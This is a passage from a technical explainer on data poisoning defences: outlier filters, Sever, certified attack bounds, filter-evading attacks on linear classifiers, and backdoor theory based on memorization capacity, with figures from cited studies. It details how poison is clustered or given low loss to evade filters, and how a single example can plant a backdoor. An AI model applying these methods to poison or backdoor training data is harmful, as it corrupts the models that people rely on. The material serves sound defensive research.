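4. Otherwise, remove the records that lie farthest out along that direction and go back to step 1.

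In the example, cutting at five standard deviations would remove all the poison and fewer than one clean record in a million. A more careful attacker would place the poison where it overlaps with the clean data, so the rule in step 4 matters. If the clean data are normally distributed, the filter can compare the number of records beyond each possible cutoff with the number expected from a normal distribution, and cut where the excess is large.

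Another rule does not require knowing the shape of the distribution. The filter scores the most extreme records by their squared distance along the chosen direction and removes those above a random cutoff between zero and the highest score, so each record's chance of removal is proportional to its score. Because the excess variance comes from the poison, the poisoned records account for at least half of the total score, so on average the filter removes at least as many poisoned records as clean ones.

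With enough data, the remaining error does not depend on d. If the defender knows the clean covariance and the tails are no heavier than those of a normal distribution, the error is of order ε√(log(1/ε)), or about 0.02 for unit variance and ε = 1%. If the defender knows only that the variance is at most σ² in every direction, the error is of order σ√ε, or 0.1 for σ = 1 and the same ε. Both figures leave out constant factors.

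No method can do much better when only an upper bound on the variance is known. The attacker can put 1% of the records 10 away from the rest, in a direction in which the clean data barely vary. This shifts the mean by 0.1 and brings the variance in that direction to about 1, which the bound allows. A clean dataset could contain a small, distant group like this one.

The guarantees depend heavily on the assumption that the clean covariance is known or bounded. Real measurements are rarely independent (neighbouring pixels, for example, tend to be bright or dark together), so some directions naturally have far more variance than average. If the clean variance in one direction were 100, a filter set for a variance of 1 would remove genuine records, and a filter that allowed 100 in every direction would miss the poison in the example. A defender who knows the clean covariance can first rescale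 the data to unit variance, but estimating the covariance from poisoned data takes far more records than estimating the mean. In the bounds by Diakonikolas, Kamath and colleagues, the number of records grows with d/ε² for the mean and d²/ε² for the covariance. For d = 10,000 and ε = 1%, that is 100 million records for the mean and a trillion for the covariance, again ignoring constants.

The filter can also do harm when data is scarce. Anderson and Phillips (2025), in *Robust High-Dimensional Mean Estimation With Low Data Size, an Empirical Study*, tested it on 500 records with 500 dimensions and 10% poison. Filtering raised the error of the mean from 2.47 to 13.49. For 10% poison, the filter is usually set to stop once the largest variance in any direction falls to about 1.7. But with n records in d dimensions, chance alone raises that variance in clean data to about (1 + √(d/n))², which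 is 4 when n = d. Clean data could therefore never satisfy the stopping rule. When Anderson and Phillips based the threshold on this formula, plus a margin, the error fell to 1.07, about what the clean records alone would give.

Even a filter that works as intended can remove genuine records. Diakonikolas and colleagues applied their covariance filter to genetic data from 1,387 Europeans. In the original data, plotting people along the two main directions of genetic variation roughly reproduces a map of Europe. Adding poisoned records destroyed the map. The filter largely restored it, which distance pruning failed to do, but it also removed some genuine records, particularly of people from Eastern Europe and Turkey. Only four people in the dataset came from Turkey, so they were real outliers in a mostly Western European sample, much like the 17 warfarin patients with rare gene variants.

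### Sever: filtering gradients

Most defenders want to train a model rather than estimate a mean, but training also depends on an average, that of the gradients of the examples' losses. Each gradient describes how an example's loss would change with each parameter, and so measures the example's pull on the model. Poison that has shifted the model must pull against the clean examples, so it also shifts the average gradient. A covariance filter can detect this even if no poisoned example has a larger gradient than an ordinary clean one.

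*Sever* (Diakonikolas, Kamath and colleagues, 2018) built a defence on this idea. It trains a model as usual, computes the gradient of every example and subtracts the average gradient. It then finds the direction in which the gradients vary most, scores each example by the squared length of its gradient along that direction, removes the highest scorers and retrains. Apart from training, the only large computation in each round is finding the top singular vector of the matrix of gradients.

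Sever's guarantee resembles the one for the mean. It assumes that there is enough clean data and that the clean gradients have variance at most σ² in every direction, whatever the model's parameters. Under these assumptions, with probability at least 90%, Sever ends at a model whose average gradient on the true clean distribution is at most of order σ√ε, plus any error left by imperfect training. This bound also does not contain d.

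A small average gradient means that small changes to the parameters would barely improve the model. If the loss is convex, it has no local minima worse than the best one, so the model must be close to the best possible. Linear regression and common linear classifiers have convex losses. Because a neural network's loss is not convex, the theorem guarantees only that the loss is nearly flat at the parameters found, and the model could still be bad.

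Diakonikolas and colleagues ran the regression experiment on data for 4,084 drug compounds with 410 features each. They designed poison to push the model towards predicting the same value for every compound, and adjusted it to evade five defences other than Sever, including filters on distance, loss and gradient size. With 10 poisoned examples for every 100 clean ones, Sever had a mean squared error of 1.42, compared with 1.51 to 2.33 for the baselines and 1.23 without poison. Most of the other filters did worse than no filter because they mainly removed clean data. Sever's error also stayed fairly low when the attack was tuned against it, although it was only slightly lower than the best baseline's.

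The difference was larger for a linear spam classifier trained on 4,137 emails from the Enron corpus. With 1% poison, Sever's worst error over 96 versions of an attack was 7.3%, while the baselines' worst errors ranged from 13.4% to 20.5%. The error without poison was 3%.

With 3% poison, Sever's worst error rose to 13.5%. In six of the 48 attacks at this level, the first model classified some of the poison correctly. These examples had a gradient of zero, so their scores were not suspicious. Once Sever had removed the other poison and retrained, the new model misclassified many of them and their scores became large. Two rounds did not remove them all, but a third reduced the error to 7.4% or less in all six cases.

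The experiments used a simpler version of Sever that removed a fixed share of examples in a fixed number of rounds, whereas the proof requires a random cutoff and a stopping rule based on the variance. Diakonikolas and colleagues also point out that real data often vary much more in a few directions than in the rest, which conflicts with the assumption of a small σ. Their datasets did not seem to have this problem.

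### A bound on every attack

Testing a filter against 96 attacks can't rule out that the 97th would succeed. For some filters it is possible to calculate a limit on the damage from any attack, and Steinhardt and colleagues did so for two that use the average of each class:

- The sphere filter removes an example if it lies too far from the average of its labelled class. This is the distance filter from the start of the section, applied to each class separately.
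- The slab filter measures only the distance along the line that joins the two class averages.

The slab filter keeps a direction that is important for telling the classes apart and ignores most of the other dimensions. In *An Investigation of Data Poisoning Defenses for Online Learning*, Wang, Jha and Chaudhuri (2019) tested three filters on online learning, where a model updates after every new example. They found the slab filter the most effective when they set it up with clean data. They also proved that only limiting the length of each input gives little protection, because an attacker can still steer the model close to any chosen target with relatively few examples.

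The calculation by Steinhardt and colleagues treats poisoning as a game. The attacker picks examples that pass the filter in order to make the loss large, and the defender then picks the model with the smallest total loss. For any fixed model θ, let

U(θ) = (average loss of θ on the clean data) + α × (largest loss of θ on any example that passes the filter),

where α is the ratio of poisoned to clean examples. No attack can raise the total loss of θ, divided by the number of clean examples, above U(θ), because at worst all the poison sits where θ does worst. Training picks the model with the lowest total loss, so the trained model's total cannot be higher than that of θ. And since losses are never negative, its loss on the clean data alone cannot be higher either. If some model has a clean loss of 0.04 and a loss of at most 0.2 on anything that passes, then at α = 30% no attack can push the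 trained model's clean loss above 0.04 + 0.3 × 0.2 = 0.10.

Every θ gives a valid bound, so the defender looks for the θ with the lowest one. The algorithm finds the worst permitted example for the current model, adjusts the model to reduce U, and repeats. Together, the examples it finds form an attack. If the loss is convex, the damage from this attack approaches the bound as the dataset grows, so for large datasets the bound does not greatly overstate the training loss an attacker can cause.

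The result extends to errors on new data under two assumptions. First, the loss on the clean training data must be close to the loss on new data, which requires enough examples and a limit on the size of the weights. Second, the filter must remove so little important clean data that the model barely changes. The calculation needs the clean dataset, so a defender can use it to test a filter's design in advance but not to certify a model already trained on suspect data. The calculation does not cover neural networks, because an attacker might steer their training into a bad local minimum.

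Steinhardt and colleagues applied the method to a linear classifier on two image tasks. MNIST-1-7 contains 13,007 handwritten ones and sevens. Dogfish contains 1,800 pictures of dogs and fish, each converted into 2,048 features by a pretrained network. They combined the two filters, used the true class averages and allowed 30 poisoned examples per 100 clean ones. The 7% limit for MNIST-1-7 given earlier comes from this calculation. The limit for Dogfish was 10%, and no attack they tried exceeded 4% on either task.

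When the filter had to estimate the class averages from the poisoned data, the error rose to 22% on Dogfish and, as already reported, to 40% on MNIST-1-7. Poison that moves a class average also rotates the line between the averages, which rotates the slab filter. The attacker could then place examples far on the wrong side of the other class, where a filter based on the true averages would have rejected them.

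A filter built on the true averages can still let harmful poison through. IMDB is a set of 25,000 film reviews that a classifier sorts into positive and negative by which of 89,527 words they contain. Adding 750 poisoned reviews (3%) raised the test error from 12% to 23%, even though all of them passed such a filter. Most of the words have little to do with whether a review is positive. Each of these words gives the attacker another way to change a review without it being filtered out, but adds almost nothing to the distance between the two classes.

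### What makes a dataset defensible

Wang and colleagues illustrate the role of dimension with two artificial online tasks. In both, a filter rejects inputs longer than 1, and the attacker adds one example for every ten clean ones. In the first task, the sign of a single feature gives the label, and the attacker can cause errors on at most 10% of the clean examples. The second task has 10,000 features, and each clean example contains only one of them. The attacker can then almost certainly cause errors on at least half of the first million clean examples. Each clean example corrects only one weight, while a poisoned example of the same length can slightly alter all 10,000. On average, 1,000 poisoned examples arrive before another clean example with the same feature.

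In *What Distributions are Robust to Indiscriminate Poisoning Attacks for Linear Learners?*, Suya, Zhang and colleagues (2023) looked for measurable properties that explain such differences. They projected each dataset onto the direction that a clean linear classifier uses to classify, and measured the separation between the class averages, the spread within the classes and the range of values available to the attacker. The table gives their results for a linear support vector machine with no filter and 3 poisoned examples per 100 clean ones. Adult is a set of census records, and the two-digit names refer to pairs of handwritten digits.

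| Dataset | Error without poison (%) | Increase with poison (points) | Separation ÷ spread | Separation ÷ attacker's range |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| MNIST 1–7 | 1.2 | 2.4 | 6.25 | 0.23 |
| MNIST 6–9 | 0.3 | 2.7 | 6.92 | 0.24 |
| Adult | 21.5 | 3.2 | 9.65 | 0.33 |
| MNIST 4–9 | 4.3 | 6.6 | 4.44 | 0.14 |
| Dogfish | 0.8 | 7.9 | 5.14 | 0.05 |
| Enron | 2.9 | 31.9 | 1.18 | 0.01 |
| Enron without borderline emails | 0.2 | 33.1 | 1.18 | 0.01 |

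Datasets with well-separated, compact classes and little room for the attacker were hard to poison even without a defence. Enron has the opposite properties, and its error rose by more than 30 points. The error without poison is a poor guide. Removing the 3% of emails closest to the decision boundary made Enron almost error-free on clean data but no safer, while the classifier for Adult made many errors from the start and gained few more. (The two ratios in the table count only test examples that the clean model classified correctly, which matters mainly for Adult.)

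Suya and colleagues also derive an upper limit on the damage that has the same form as U(θ), with the clean model as θ. Good separation lowers the first term, and restricting the attacker to a narrow range lowers the second. Seven datasets can't establish a cause, but when the researchers changed one property of MNIST 1–7 at a time, its vulnerability also changed gradually.

A filter mainly reduces the attacker's range. When Suya and colleagues protected Enron with the sphere and slab filters, the ratio of separation to range rose from 0.01 to 0.11, but the ratio of separation to spread stayed at 1.18. The error under attack fell only from 34.8% to 28.8%. On the same corpus and with the same share of poison, Sever kept the error to at most 7.4% after three rounds, though against attacks designed to get past other filters.

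## Linear classifiers against an attacker who knows the filter

Even simple models can be vulnerable to poisoned data. Koh and colleagues added three poisoned emails for every hundred clean ones to the training data of a linear spam classifier, and its error rose from 3% to 24%. The attack worked against each of five common outlier filters.

### Attacker and defender

Koh and colleagues describe poisoning as a game between an attacker who tries to raise the test error and a defender who tries to lower it. The attacker sees the clean training data and the test set, knows how the defender will train, and adds up to 3 poisoned examples per 100 clean ones (α = 3%). The defender receives the mixture, removes the most anomalous 5% of each class and trains on the rest.

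The defender uses one of five anomaly scores:

- **Centroid distance:** the distance from an example to the average of its class, as in the sphere filter.
- **Slab:** the same distance, measured only along the line between the two class averages.
- **Loss:** how badly a model trained on all the data, including the poison, fits the example.
- **Low-rank reconstruction:** the part of an example that lies outside the few directions in which most of the data vary.
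- **Nearest neighbours:** the distance to the fifth-nearest neighbour.

The attacker doesn't know which score the defender will choose, so the poison has to pass all five. Koh and colleagues therefore judge an attack by its result against the filter that limits it most.

### Clusters look normal

The last three scores can change a lot when a few examples change. If an attacker puts many poisoned examples at almost the same spot, the fifth-nearest neighbour of each one is another poisoned example, at a distance close to zero. The filter then ranks the poison among the most ordinary data in the set. In the Enron spam dataset, 3% is 124 emails, enough for two clusters of 62.

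Clustering the poisoned points also helps them evade the other two filters. A dense cluster can create one of the main directions in which the data vary, so low-rank reconstruction leaves only a small residual. Training is also more likely to fit a cluster than a single odd example, because fitting one member fits the rest and reduces the total loss more. The clustered points then have low loss.

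A defender could delete exact duplicates, but the attacker can add a little random variation to each copy without breaking up the cluster.

### Harmful points that the filter permits

Clustering the poisoned examples doesn't get them past the centroid and slab filters, because 3% poison barely moves a class average. But that stability also lets the attacker work out from the clean data which examples the defender will keep, and look for the most harmful ones among them.

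A support vector machine is a linear classifier that computes a score from the inputs and predicts the class from the score's sign. With labels y of +1 and −1, its loss for one example is max(0, 1 − y × score), known as the hinge loss. The loss is zero if the score has the right sign and an absolute value of at least 1. Otherwise, it grows linearly and without limit as y × score decreases.

Suppose there is one input x, with every clean positive example at +1 and every clean negative example at −1. The score is wx, and w = 1 fits the clean data perfectly. The attacker adds mislabelled examples, half of them negatives at +u and half positives at −u. For w between −1/u and 1, each clean example pulls w up with strength 1, and each poisoned example pulls it down with strength u. If αu is greater than 1, the total downward pull is stronger, and training ends at w = −1/u, which misclassifies every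 clean example. For α = 3%, this requires u to be greater than 33.

A filter prevents this easily. If it removes every point more than 10 away from the true average of its class, u can be at most 9, and the attacker needs an α above 11%. With thousands of inputs, this kind of filter is much weaker, because it must allow points far from the average, and the attacker can put poisoned points that full distance away in one harmful direction.

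Wang and colleagues studied when a permitted region stops an attacker from steering online logistic regression to a chosen target model. To treat both classes alike, they flip the sign of the inputs of all negative examples. If the permitted examples then fit inside a convex region with no point in the direction from the starting model to the target, no amount of poison can produce the target. (A region is convex if it contains the straight line between any two of its points.) But if the region includes even a short line from zero in the direction the attacker must move the trained model, relatively few poisoned examples are enough. In their experiments, the slab filter could rule out a fully reversed classifier while keeping 70% to 80% of the clean examples.

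At 3 poisoned examples per 100 clean ones, most of the damage from Koh and colleagues' attack on Enron came from examples that a filter fitted to clean data would also have let through. The attack gained only a few percentage points from tracking how the poison shifted the filter. This weakness is different from the contaminated averages described earlier, which mattered most at 30 per 100.

### Two points are enough

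Koh and colleagues proved that an attacker can cluster the poison without weakening the attack on two-class support vector machines and logistic regression, if the permitted region is fixed and convex for each class. Any model that the attacker can produce with some number of poisoned examples can then also result from at most that number placed at only two distinct points, one per class.

The reason is easiest to see for the support vector machine. An example with zero loss does not affect the weights. Any other example contributes its input vector, multiplied by its label (+1 or −1), to the weight update. Sixty poisoned positive examples with nonzero loss therefore contribute 60 times their average, the same as 60 copies of that average. Because the permitted region is convex, it also contains the average. Because the score is linear, the average also has nonzero loss, so the copies still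 affect the weights. In logistic regression, examples affect the weights by different amounts, so the proof uses a weighted average.

Four of the five scores define convex regions. The nearest-neighbour score doesn't, but it still accepts clusters. The theorem has two gaps: it may require a fractional number of copies of a point, and it doesn't account for how a real filter's permitted region shifts when the poison changes. Koh and colleagues expect the shift to favour the attacker, because filters tend to accept clusters. With k classes, the attacker may need up to k(k − 1) distinct points, or 90 for the ten digits.

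Suya and colleagues calculated the best possible attack on a simplified classifier with one input and two normally distributed classes. Under mild conditions, an optimal attack puts all the poison at the two ends of the permitted range, as in the example above. It either reverses the classifier or shifts its boundary.

Searching for two points also takes much less computation than searching for hundreds. Koh and colleagues built three attacks. The fastest took 27 seconds on two processor cores to find poison that raised the error on the Enron dataset to 17%, and the slowest took almost five hours.

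### Results on four datasets

The table shows the highest errors Koh and colleagues reported with 3 poisoned examples per 100 clean ones, with a filter in place.

| Dataset | Training examples | Features | Error without poison | Error with poison |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| MNIST-1-7 (digits) | 13,007 | 784 | 0.7% | almost unchanged |
| Dogfish (photographs) | 1,800 | 2,048 | 1.3% | 8% |
| Enron (spam) | 4,137 | 5,116 | 2.9% | 23.7% |
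| IMDB (film reviews) | 25,000 | 89,527 | 11.9% | 29.2% |

On Enron, each poisoned example per 100 clean ones added about seven percentage points of error. This is possible only because training minimizes the hinge loss rather than the number of mistakes. If it minimized mistakes, p poisoned examples could cause at most p additional mistakes on the clean training data, since the best clean model gets at most p of the poisoned examples wrong. The error on that data could then rise by no more than 3 points. But minimizing mistakes is computationally hard, and the hinge loss used instead has no upper limit. In the small example, one poisoned example at u = 34 has a loss of 35 under the correct classifier.

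Koh and colleagues suspected that Enron and IMDB were easier to attack because they have more dimensions and less clearly separated classes. Measurements by Suya and colleagues support this. For IMDB, which is not in the earlier table, the ratio of class separation to the attacker's range is 0.002, the lowest they measured.

Suya and colleagues also trained linear classifiers to tell trucks from ships using features from neural networks of increasing quality. As the networks improved, the classes became better separated and poisoning did less damage. The correlation between damage and either of their two ratios was −0.98. A defender may therefore gain more from better features than from a stricter filter, provided nobody has poisoned the network that produces the features.

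According to Koh and colleagues, the centroid filter is essential because an attacker can change the model arbitrarily without a limit on distance from the centroid. The slab filter lowered the error under attack by a few percentage points on each dataset, and the loss filter did the same on Enron. Dropping the low-rank and nearest-neighbour filters would have made no difference.

Suya and colleagues measured how much the centroid and slab filters help when combined. The filters helped most on MNIST-1-7, the easiest dataset to defend, where they cut the increase in error from 7.7 points to 1.0 with 10 poisoned examples per 100 clean ones. They roughly halved the increase on Dogfish and helped much less on Enron.

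### Low loss and strong regularization

Poison can have a lower loss than the clean data it contradicts, although defenders often assume the opposite. As with residuals in linear regression, the defender measures the loss with a model that the poison has already changed. In the small example with u = 34, training ends at w = −1/34. Every poisoned example has a loss of 0 and every clean one has a loss of 1.03, so a loss filter would discard only clean data.

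With real data, the attacker can aim for the same result by first choosing a bad model that still fits the clean training data fairly well, then using only poison that this model would also fit well. If training moves towards the chosen model, the poison does not have unusually high loss, so the loss filter does not remove it.

This precaution made a large difference on Enron. An earlier attack by Steinhardt and colleagues looked for permitted examples with a high loss and, even with improvements, reached only 10% error against the loss filter. When Koh and colleagues also required a low loss under the chosen bad model, the error reached 23.7%. Yang, Liu and Mirzasoleiman (2022), in *Not All Poisons are Created Equal*, found that, in deep networks too, dropping the highest-loss examples removed mostly clean data and missed much of the effective poison.

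Regularization, the penalty on large weights, limits how far any one example can move the model, but strengthening it isn't a reliable defence against poisoning. Koh and colleagues varied the penalty a hundredfold on Enron while keeping the poison the same. With the centroid filter in place, a stronger penalty generally led to a higher error. They explain that a heavily penalized model can't fit both the poison and the clean data well. A weakly penalized spam classifier could fit some of the poison by giving a large weight to a word that is rare elsewhere. A strong penalty discourages such large weights, so fitting the poison also changes weights that are needed to classify clean emails.

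This also suggests that the attacks don't depend on overfitting, since regularization would have weakened them if they did. But the effect varied with the filter, and stronger regularization sometimes made the loss filter more effective because the model fitted the poison less well than the attacker had planned.

*Hyperparameter Learning under Data Poisoning* (2023) found that regularization significantly reduced the damage from general attacks when the defender used a small trusted dataset to choose the strength of the penalty in response to the poison. This is compatible with the less favourable result from Koh and colleagues, who changed the strength without any knowledge of the attack, because a trusted dataset lets the defender see which strength works.

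### When the attacker knows less

Koh and colleagues deliberately assumed a worst case, in which the attacker knows the exact training data, the test set and the defender's settings. Few real attackers would know all three. Knowing the test set is more realistic when the attacker wants errors on particular examples, because the attacker chooses those examples.

They also tested what happens when the attacker is wrong about how the defender trains. When the defender used a tenth of the regularization the attacker expected, the error from one attack on Enron fell below 10% against the centroid filter, but another attack still caused 22% error. When the defender made a single pass through the data or used logistic regression instead of a support vector machine, the attacks stayed effective against four of the five filters. The loss filter reduced the damage considerably, because poison can have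 a low loss only if the attacker correctly predicts the final model. Scoring examples with a model the attacker doesn't expect may therefore help, at least until the attacker leaves a wider safety margin.

In all of these tests, the attacker still had the clean data and the test set. Suya and colleagues show that access to the test set can make an attack look much more harmful than it would be on new images. On Dogfish without a filter, the strongest attack raised the error to 31.8% on the test images but to only 6.5% on the clean training images, because the poison exploited peculiarities of the 600 test images.

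Wang and colleagues gave the attacker less knowledge and control. Their attacker saw only the examples that had already arrived and supplied 10% of the stream at random times. The defender had fitted the filter to clean data, and errors were usually lowest when the threshold kept 70% or 90% of the clean examples. Poisoning had little effect on a breast cancer dataset with nine features. On film reviews reduced to 100 features and with a weak filter, the attacker could still cause more errors than there were poisoned examples. The clustered attack by Koh and colleagues did poorly in a related test because it ignored the order in which an online learner sees its data.

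The attacks by Koh and colleagues also leave traces that the five scores do not measure. Each poisoned email is a set of word counts that need not correspond to readable sentences, and its label may look wrong to a reader. Koh and colleagues assumed that the datasets were too large for anyone to check by hand.

### How to test a filter fairly

The same filters look much more effective against older attacks. On Enron, Koh and colleagues tried a label-flipping attack that added test examples with reversed labels to the training data. With 3% poison and only the centroid filter, the error rose by just 2 points. A common gradient-based attack, adapted to stay within the limits of the centroid and slab filters but without clustering, never pushed the error above 10%. A defender who had tested only these attacks would have expected less than half the possible damage.

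A fair test therefore fixes the filter and its threshold before the attacker designs poison against it. The attacker should also try several ways to evade the filter, because one failed attack may only mean that the search was poor. *Detect, Unlearn, Restore* (2026) includes such a test for models that summarize text. Its filter, which scores examples by their influence on the model, caught 90.4% of the poison under ordinary attacks, but 73.8% when the attacker spread the poison evenly from low to high influence. A separate check of the trained models still identified all the poisoned ones.

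To measure general damage, the defender should test on data that the attacker has never seen, or the result may be as misleading as the one on Dogfish. For attacks on particular examples, Xu, Zhang and colleagues (2025) argue in *Are Targeted Data Poisoning Attacks as Effective as We Think?* that average success over randomly chosen targets obscures how well the attack works on the most vulnerable ones. They show that a clean model can be used to predict which examples are easy to poison, so a defender can test the most vulnerable ones directly.

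The test should also include a run without poison, because filtering can increase error even on clean data. In the experiments by Suya and colleagues, the centroid and slab filters raised the error on clean MNIST-1-7 from 1.2% to 2.4%. That increase is worth accepting if 10% poison is likely, but not if there is none.

Certified bounds, where they apply, give more assurance than any such test. A better description of normal data may not be enough to stop an attacker. Koh and colleagues note that for many distributions, including the multivariate normal, an attacker can substantially shift the data's averages and other statistics even when the defender has a perfect model of the clean data. *Phantom Transfer* (Draganov, Dur and colleagues, 2026) tested a case in which the defender knew exactly how the attacker had placed the poison, and the poison still survived all 11 of the data-level defences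 tried.

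## Why the error test fails when the model can fit everything

A residual filter works only if the model cannot fit every example. No straight line passes through all eight points of the small regression example, so some points had to have large residuals, even if the wrong ones did. A polynomial of degree six leaves no residuals at all. The curve

y = x − x(x − 1)(x − 2)(x − 3)(x − 4)(x − 5) / 720

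passes through the six clean points, where the product is zero, and through the two poisoned points at (7,0), where the product is 5,040 and the fraction is 7. A filter that ranks the points by residual then has nothing to rank.

The curve also has large errors only outside the range 0 to 5, where nobody may test it, whereas the same two points made the straight line wrong almost everywhere. Between 0 and 5, the curve stays within 0.024 of the true line y = x, so a test on inputs in that range would find almost nothing wrong. At x = 6 it predicts 5, and at x = 7 it predicts the attacker's value, 0.

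TRIM, which repeatedly drops the worst-fitting points and refits, can't help here. A degree-six polynomial fits any six of the eight points exactly, so the loss is zero from the first round and cannot fall further. Unless errors tie, TRIM keeps whichever six points it drew at the start, and only one of the 28 possible draws is free of poison. With a straight line, seven of the 28 draws led to the right answer.

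Like the polynomial, neural networks with many parameters can fit both clean and poisoned data. Manoj and Blum (2021), in *Excess Capacity and Backdoor Poisoning*, trained a small image network on handwritten digits with 5% to 30% backdoor poison. The network misclassified 1% of its training images at every poisoning rate, the same as without poison.

### What is left of the error bound

The proof of Theorem 2, the bound on TRIM's error, does not depend on the model being linear, so the bound holds for deep networks too. It also holds for any other nonnegative loss. As before, it applies only to the global optimum, which is even harder to find for a network.

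However, the bound is not useful for a model that can fit everything. It limits the error on at least (1 − α)n of the clean training points, and a network with a backdoor also has a small error on those points. With 5% of the training images poisoned, the digit network misclassified 1% of all its training images, so at most about 1.05% of the clean ones. It still assigned the attacker's label to almost every test image with the trigger.

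A linear model that fits most of the clean training points well usually predicts well elsewhere too. In the example, a line that passes through any two of the clean points must also be right at x = 7. A degree-six polynomial has seven coefficients, so it can pass through all six clean points and still take any value at x = 7, and the poisoned data determines that value.

Neural networks often predict new clean data well, although Manoj and Blum note that traditional learning theory cannot explain why. But we can infer little from this about how the networks handle inputs with a trigger, which ordinary test data do not contain.

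### Memorization capacity

Manoj and Blum worked out when a backdoor is possible. They consider two classes and an attacker who takes examples of one class, adds a trigger and labels them as the other class. The trigger must not change the true class. For example, a seven with a mark in the corner is still a seven. The defender then picks any model from a given family of models, as long as it makes no errors on the clean and poisoned training examples. The attack succeeds if this model is almost always right on clean inputs and almost always gives the attacker's label to inputs with the trigger.

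The answer depends on a quantity called memorization capacity. A model class can memorize k non-overlapping sets of inputs if, for each of the 2ᵏ ways to give every set one of the two labels, it contains a model that assigns those labels and is still right on real data with probability 1. The memorization capacity is the largest k for which such sets exist. It cannot exceed the VC dimension, a standard measure of flexibility equal to the largest number of single points that a model class can label in every possible way.

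A backdoor exists exactly when the capacity is at least 1, counting only sets that the attacker can produce with a permitted trigger. In that case, some model labels the real data correctly and the triggered inputs as the attacker wants, so it makes no training errors. With enough real and triggered examples, any other model without training errors must behave nearly the same way.

Conversely, if an attack can succeed to any desired accuracy, the capacity is at least 1. Real inputs must almost never fall among the triggered ones, because otherwise the model would get those real inputs wrong and its clean error could not be arbitrarily small. The true classifier and the backdoored model therefore agree on real data but disagree on the triggered set, so the model class can give that set either label, as a capacity of at least 1 requires.

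The number of poisoned examples an attacker needs depends on how flexible the model class is and on the success rate the attacker wants, but not on the number of clean examples. So ε can be tiny in a large enough dataset, which matters for language models trained on billions of documents. A capacity of k lets an attacker plant k backdoors at once.

### Linear models with and without spare capacity

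A linear classifier can have no memorization capacity at all. Suppose that real data can occur anywhere in a convex region and that the attacker must also stay inside it. If two linear classifiers disagree anywhere in the region, they disagree on a whole wedge of it, and some real data fall in that wedge. A classifier that is right on all real data therefore has no freedom left. (The proof leaves out inputs that lie exactly on the boundary between the classes.)

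The result changes if the data fill only s of the d available dimensions. The capacity is then at least d − s, because each unused dimension leaves room for one backdoor. Suppose one corner pixel is black (value 0) in every clean image, and the classifier's scores on clean images range from −5 to 5. Giving that pixel a weight of 10 changes no clean prediction, because the weight is always multiplied by 0. If an attacker sets the pixel to 1, the score rises by 10, to at least 5, whatever else the image shows.

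The attacker does not need to know which directions are unused. Manoj and Blum prove that a random direction works with high probability if d is large enough compared with s and the classes are well separated. A random direction then lies mostly outside the space that the data occupy.

A single poisoned example can be enough to create a backdoor. *Provable one-poison backdoor attacks on linear models and ReLU neural networks* (2025) considers an example that points in a direction in which the clean data do not vary. For a linear classifier, the backdoor is certain to work if the example extends more than 1/√C in that direction, where C is the regularization parameter. If the clean data do vary in that direction, the attacker needs a stronger example to outweigh them, and the backdoor has a small chance of failing.

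Spare capacity therefore matters more than depth, and many linear classifiers have plenty of it. The Enron spam data have 5,116 features but only 4,137 training emails, so the emails leave at least 979 directions in feature space unused. The defender cannot tell from the training data alone whether future emails will use any of them.

Spare capacity can also exist where clean data cover every possible input. For example, suppose a classifier takes one input between 0 and 1. The true label changes s times along this range, and the model's output can change up to d times. Labelling one isolated point differently from its neighbours takes two changes, so the spare capacity is at least (d − s)/2, rounded down. If the true label changes once and the model's output can change nine times, the attacker can choose the labels of four points.

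A capacity of zero rules out backdoors that leave the clean predictions intact, but not attacks that raise the clean error, such as those on spam classifiers in the previous section. The theorem also assumes that the defender's final model is right on essentially all real data. With a finite training set, a direction in which clean data vary only slightly may be almost as useful to an attacker as one in which they do not vary at all.

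### Making contamination visible again

If spare capacity hides the poison, restricting the model should expose it. Manoj and Blum prove this for linear classifiers with a limit on weight size. Suppose every clean example lies at least γ from the best boundary between the classes. A weight vector of length 1/γ can then give every clean example a score of at least 1 on the correct side. The defender limits weight vectors to that length, and the attacker may use only triggers of length γ or less.

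A model that fits a clean negative example gives it a score of −1 or lower. To fit the poisoned copy equally well, the model must give that copy a score of at least +1, so the trigger must raise the score by at least 2. But a trigger can raise the score by at most its own length times the length of the weight vector, which is γ × 1/γ = 1, so no permitted model can fit both examples. With enough clean and poisoned data, some loss must therefore remain, even though a permitted model could fit the clean data alone with no loss.

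The defender can tell from the remaining loss that the dataset is contaminated, but not which examples are poisoned. The defender also has to know γ, or at least not overestimate the weights that clean data require. The argument does not hold for triggers of length 2γ or more, which can raise the score by the required 2.

Adversarial training applies a similar restriction to neural networks. Before each training step, the algorithm looks for small changes to the images that maximize the network's error, then trains on the changed images. The network must therefore classify a clean seven as a seven after any small change, including the addition of the attacker's trigger. But a poisoned seven with the same trigger is labeled zero, so even a network that could memorize every original image cannot satisfy both requirements.

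Adversarial training thus creates the kind of conflict that was missing when Müller and colleagues' nonlinear regression models fit the poisoned data with little harm.

Manoj and Blum tested the idea on the digits, using a faint X in the top left corner as the trigger and zero as the target label. Neither the attacker nor the training algorithm could change a pixel by more than 0.3 on a scale from 0 to 1. All results are percentages.

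| Poisoning rate | Training error, ordinary | Training error, adversarial | Clean test error, adversarial | Attack success, ordinary | Attack success, adversarial |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 1 | 2 | 2 | 0 | 0 |
| 5 | 1 | 7 | 3 | 100 | 0 |
| 15 | 1 | 17 | 3 | 100 | 1 |
| 20 | 1 | 22 | 3 | 100 | 0 |
| 30 | 1 | 33 | 6 | 100 | 5 |

With adversarial training, the training error rises by about as much as the poisoning rate, because the network learns little of the poison. An error filter might then work again. At 15% poison, the network misclassifies 17% of the training images. If it misclassifies nearly all the poisoned ones, as the 1% attack success rate suggests, a filter that removed every misclassified image would have a recall of about 99% and a precision of nearly 90%.

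Manoj and Blum chose these digits because adversarial training works reasonably well on the clean version, where the network misclassifies only 9% of training images after the worst small change to each. This error could be much higher on harder images, and a defender might not notice a few more percentage points. Adversarial training also takes far more computation, and here it doubled the clean test error from 1% to 2%.

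### Filtering and robust learning are nearly the same problem

Manoj and Blum show that training a model by a method immune to poison is no easier than searching for the poison. They compare filtering with robust learning. In filtering, the defender must find a subset of the data clean enough for adversarial training to produce a model resistant to all permitted triggers. In robust learning, the defender must produce such a model but can use any method.

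A filter that keeps nearly all the clean data and removes enough poison gives a robust learner for poisoning rates up to one third. Conversely, a learner that tolerates a rate of 2ε gives a filter for a rate of ε, for ε up to one sixth. Manoj and Blum attribute the factor of two to a limitation of their analysis. Any training method that reliably resists backdoors can therefore be used, at least indirectly, to find enough of the poison.

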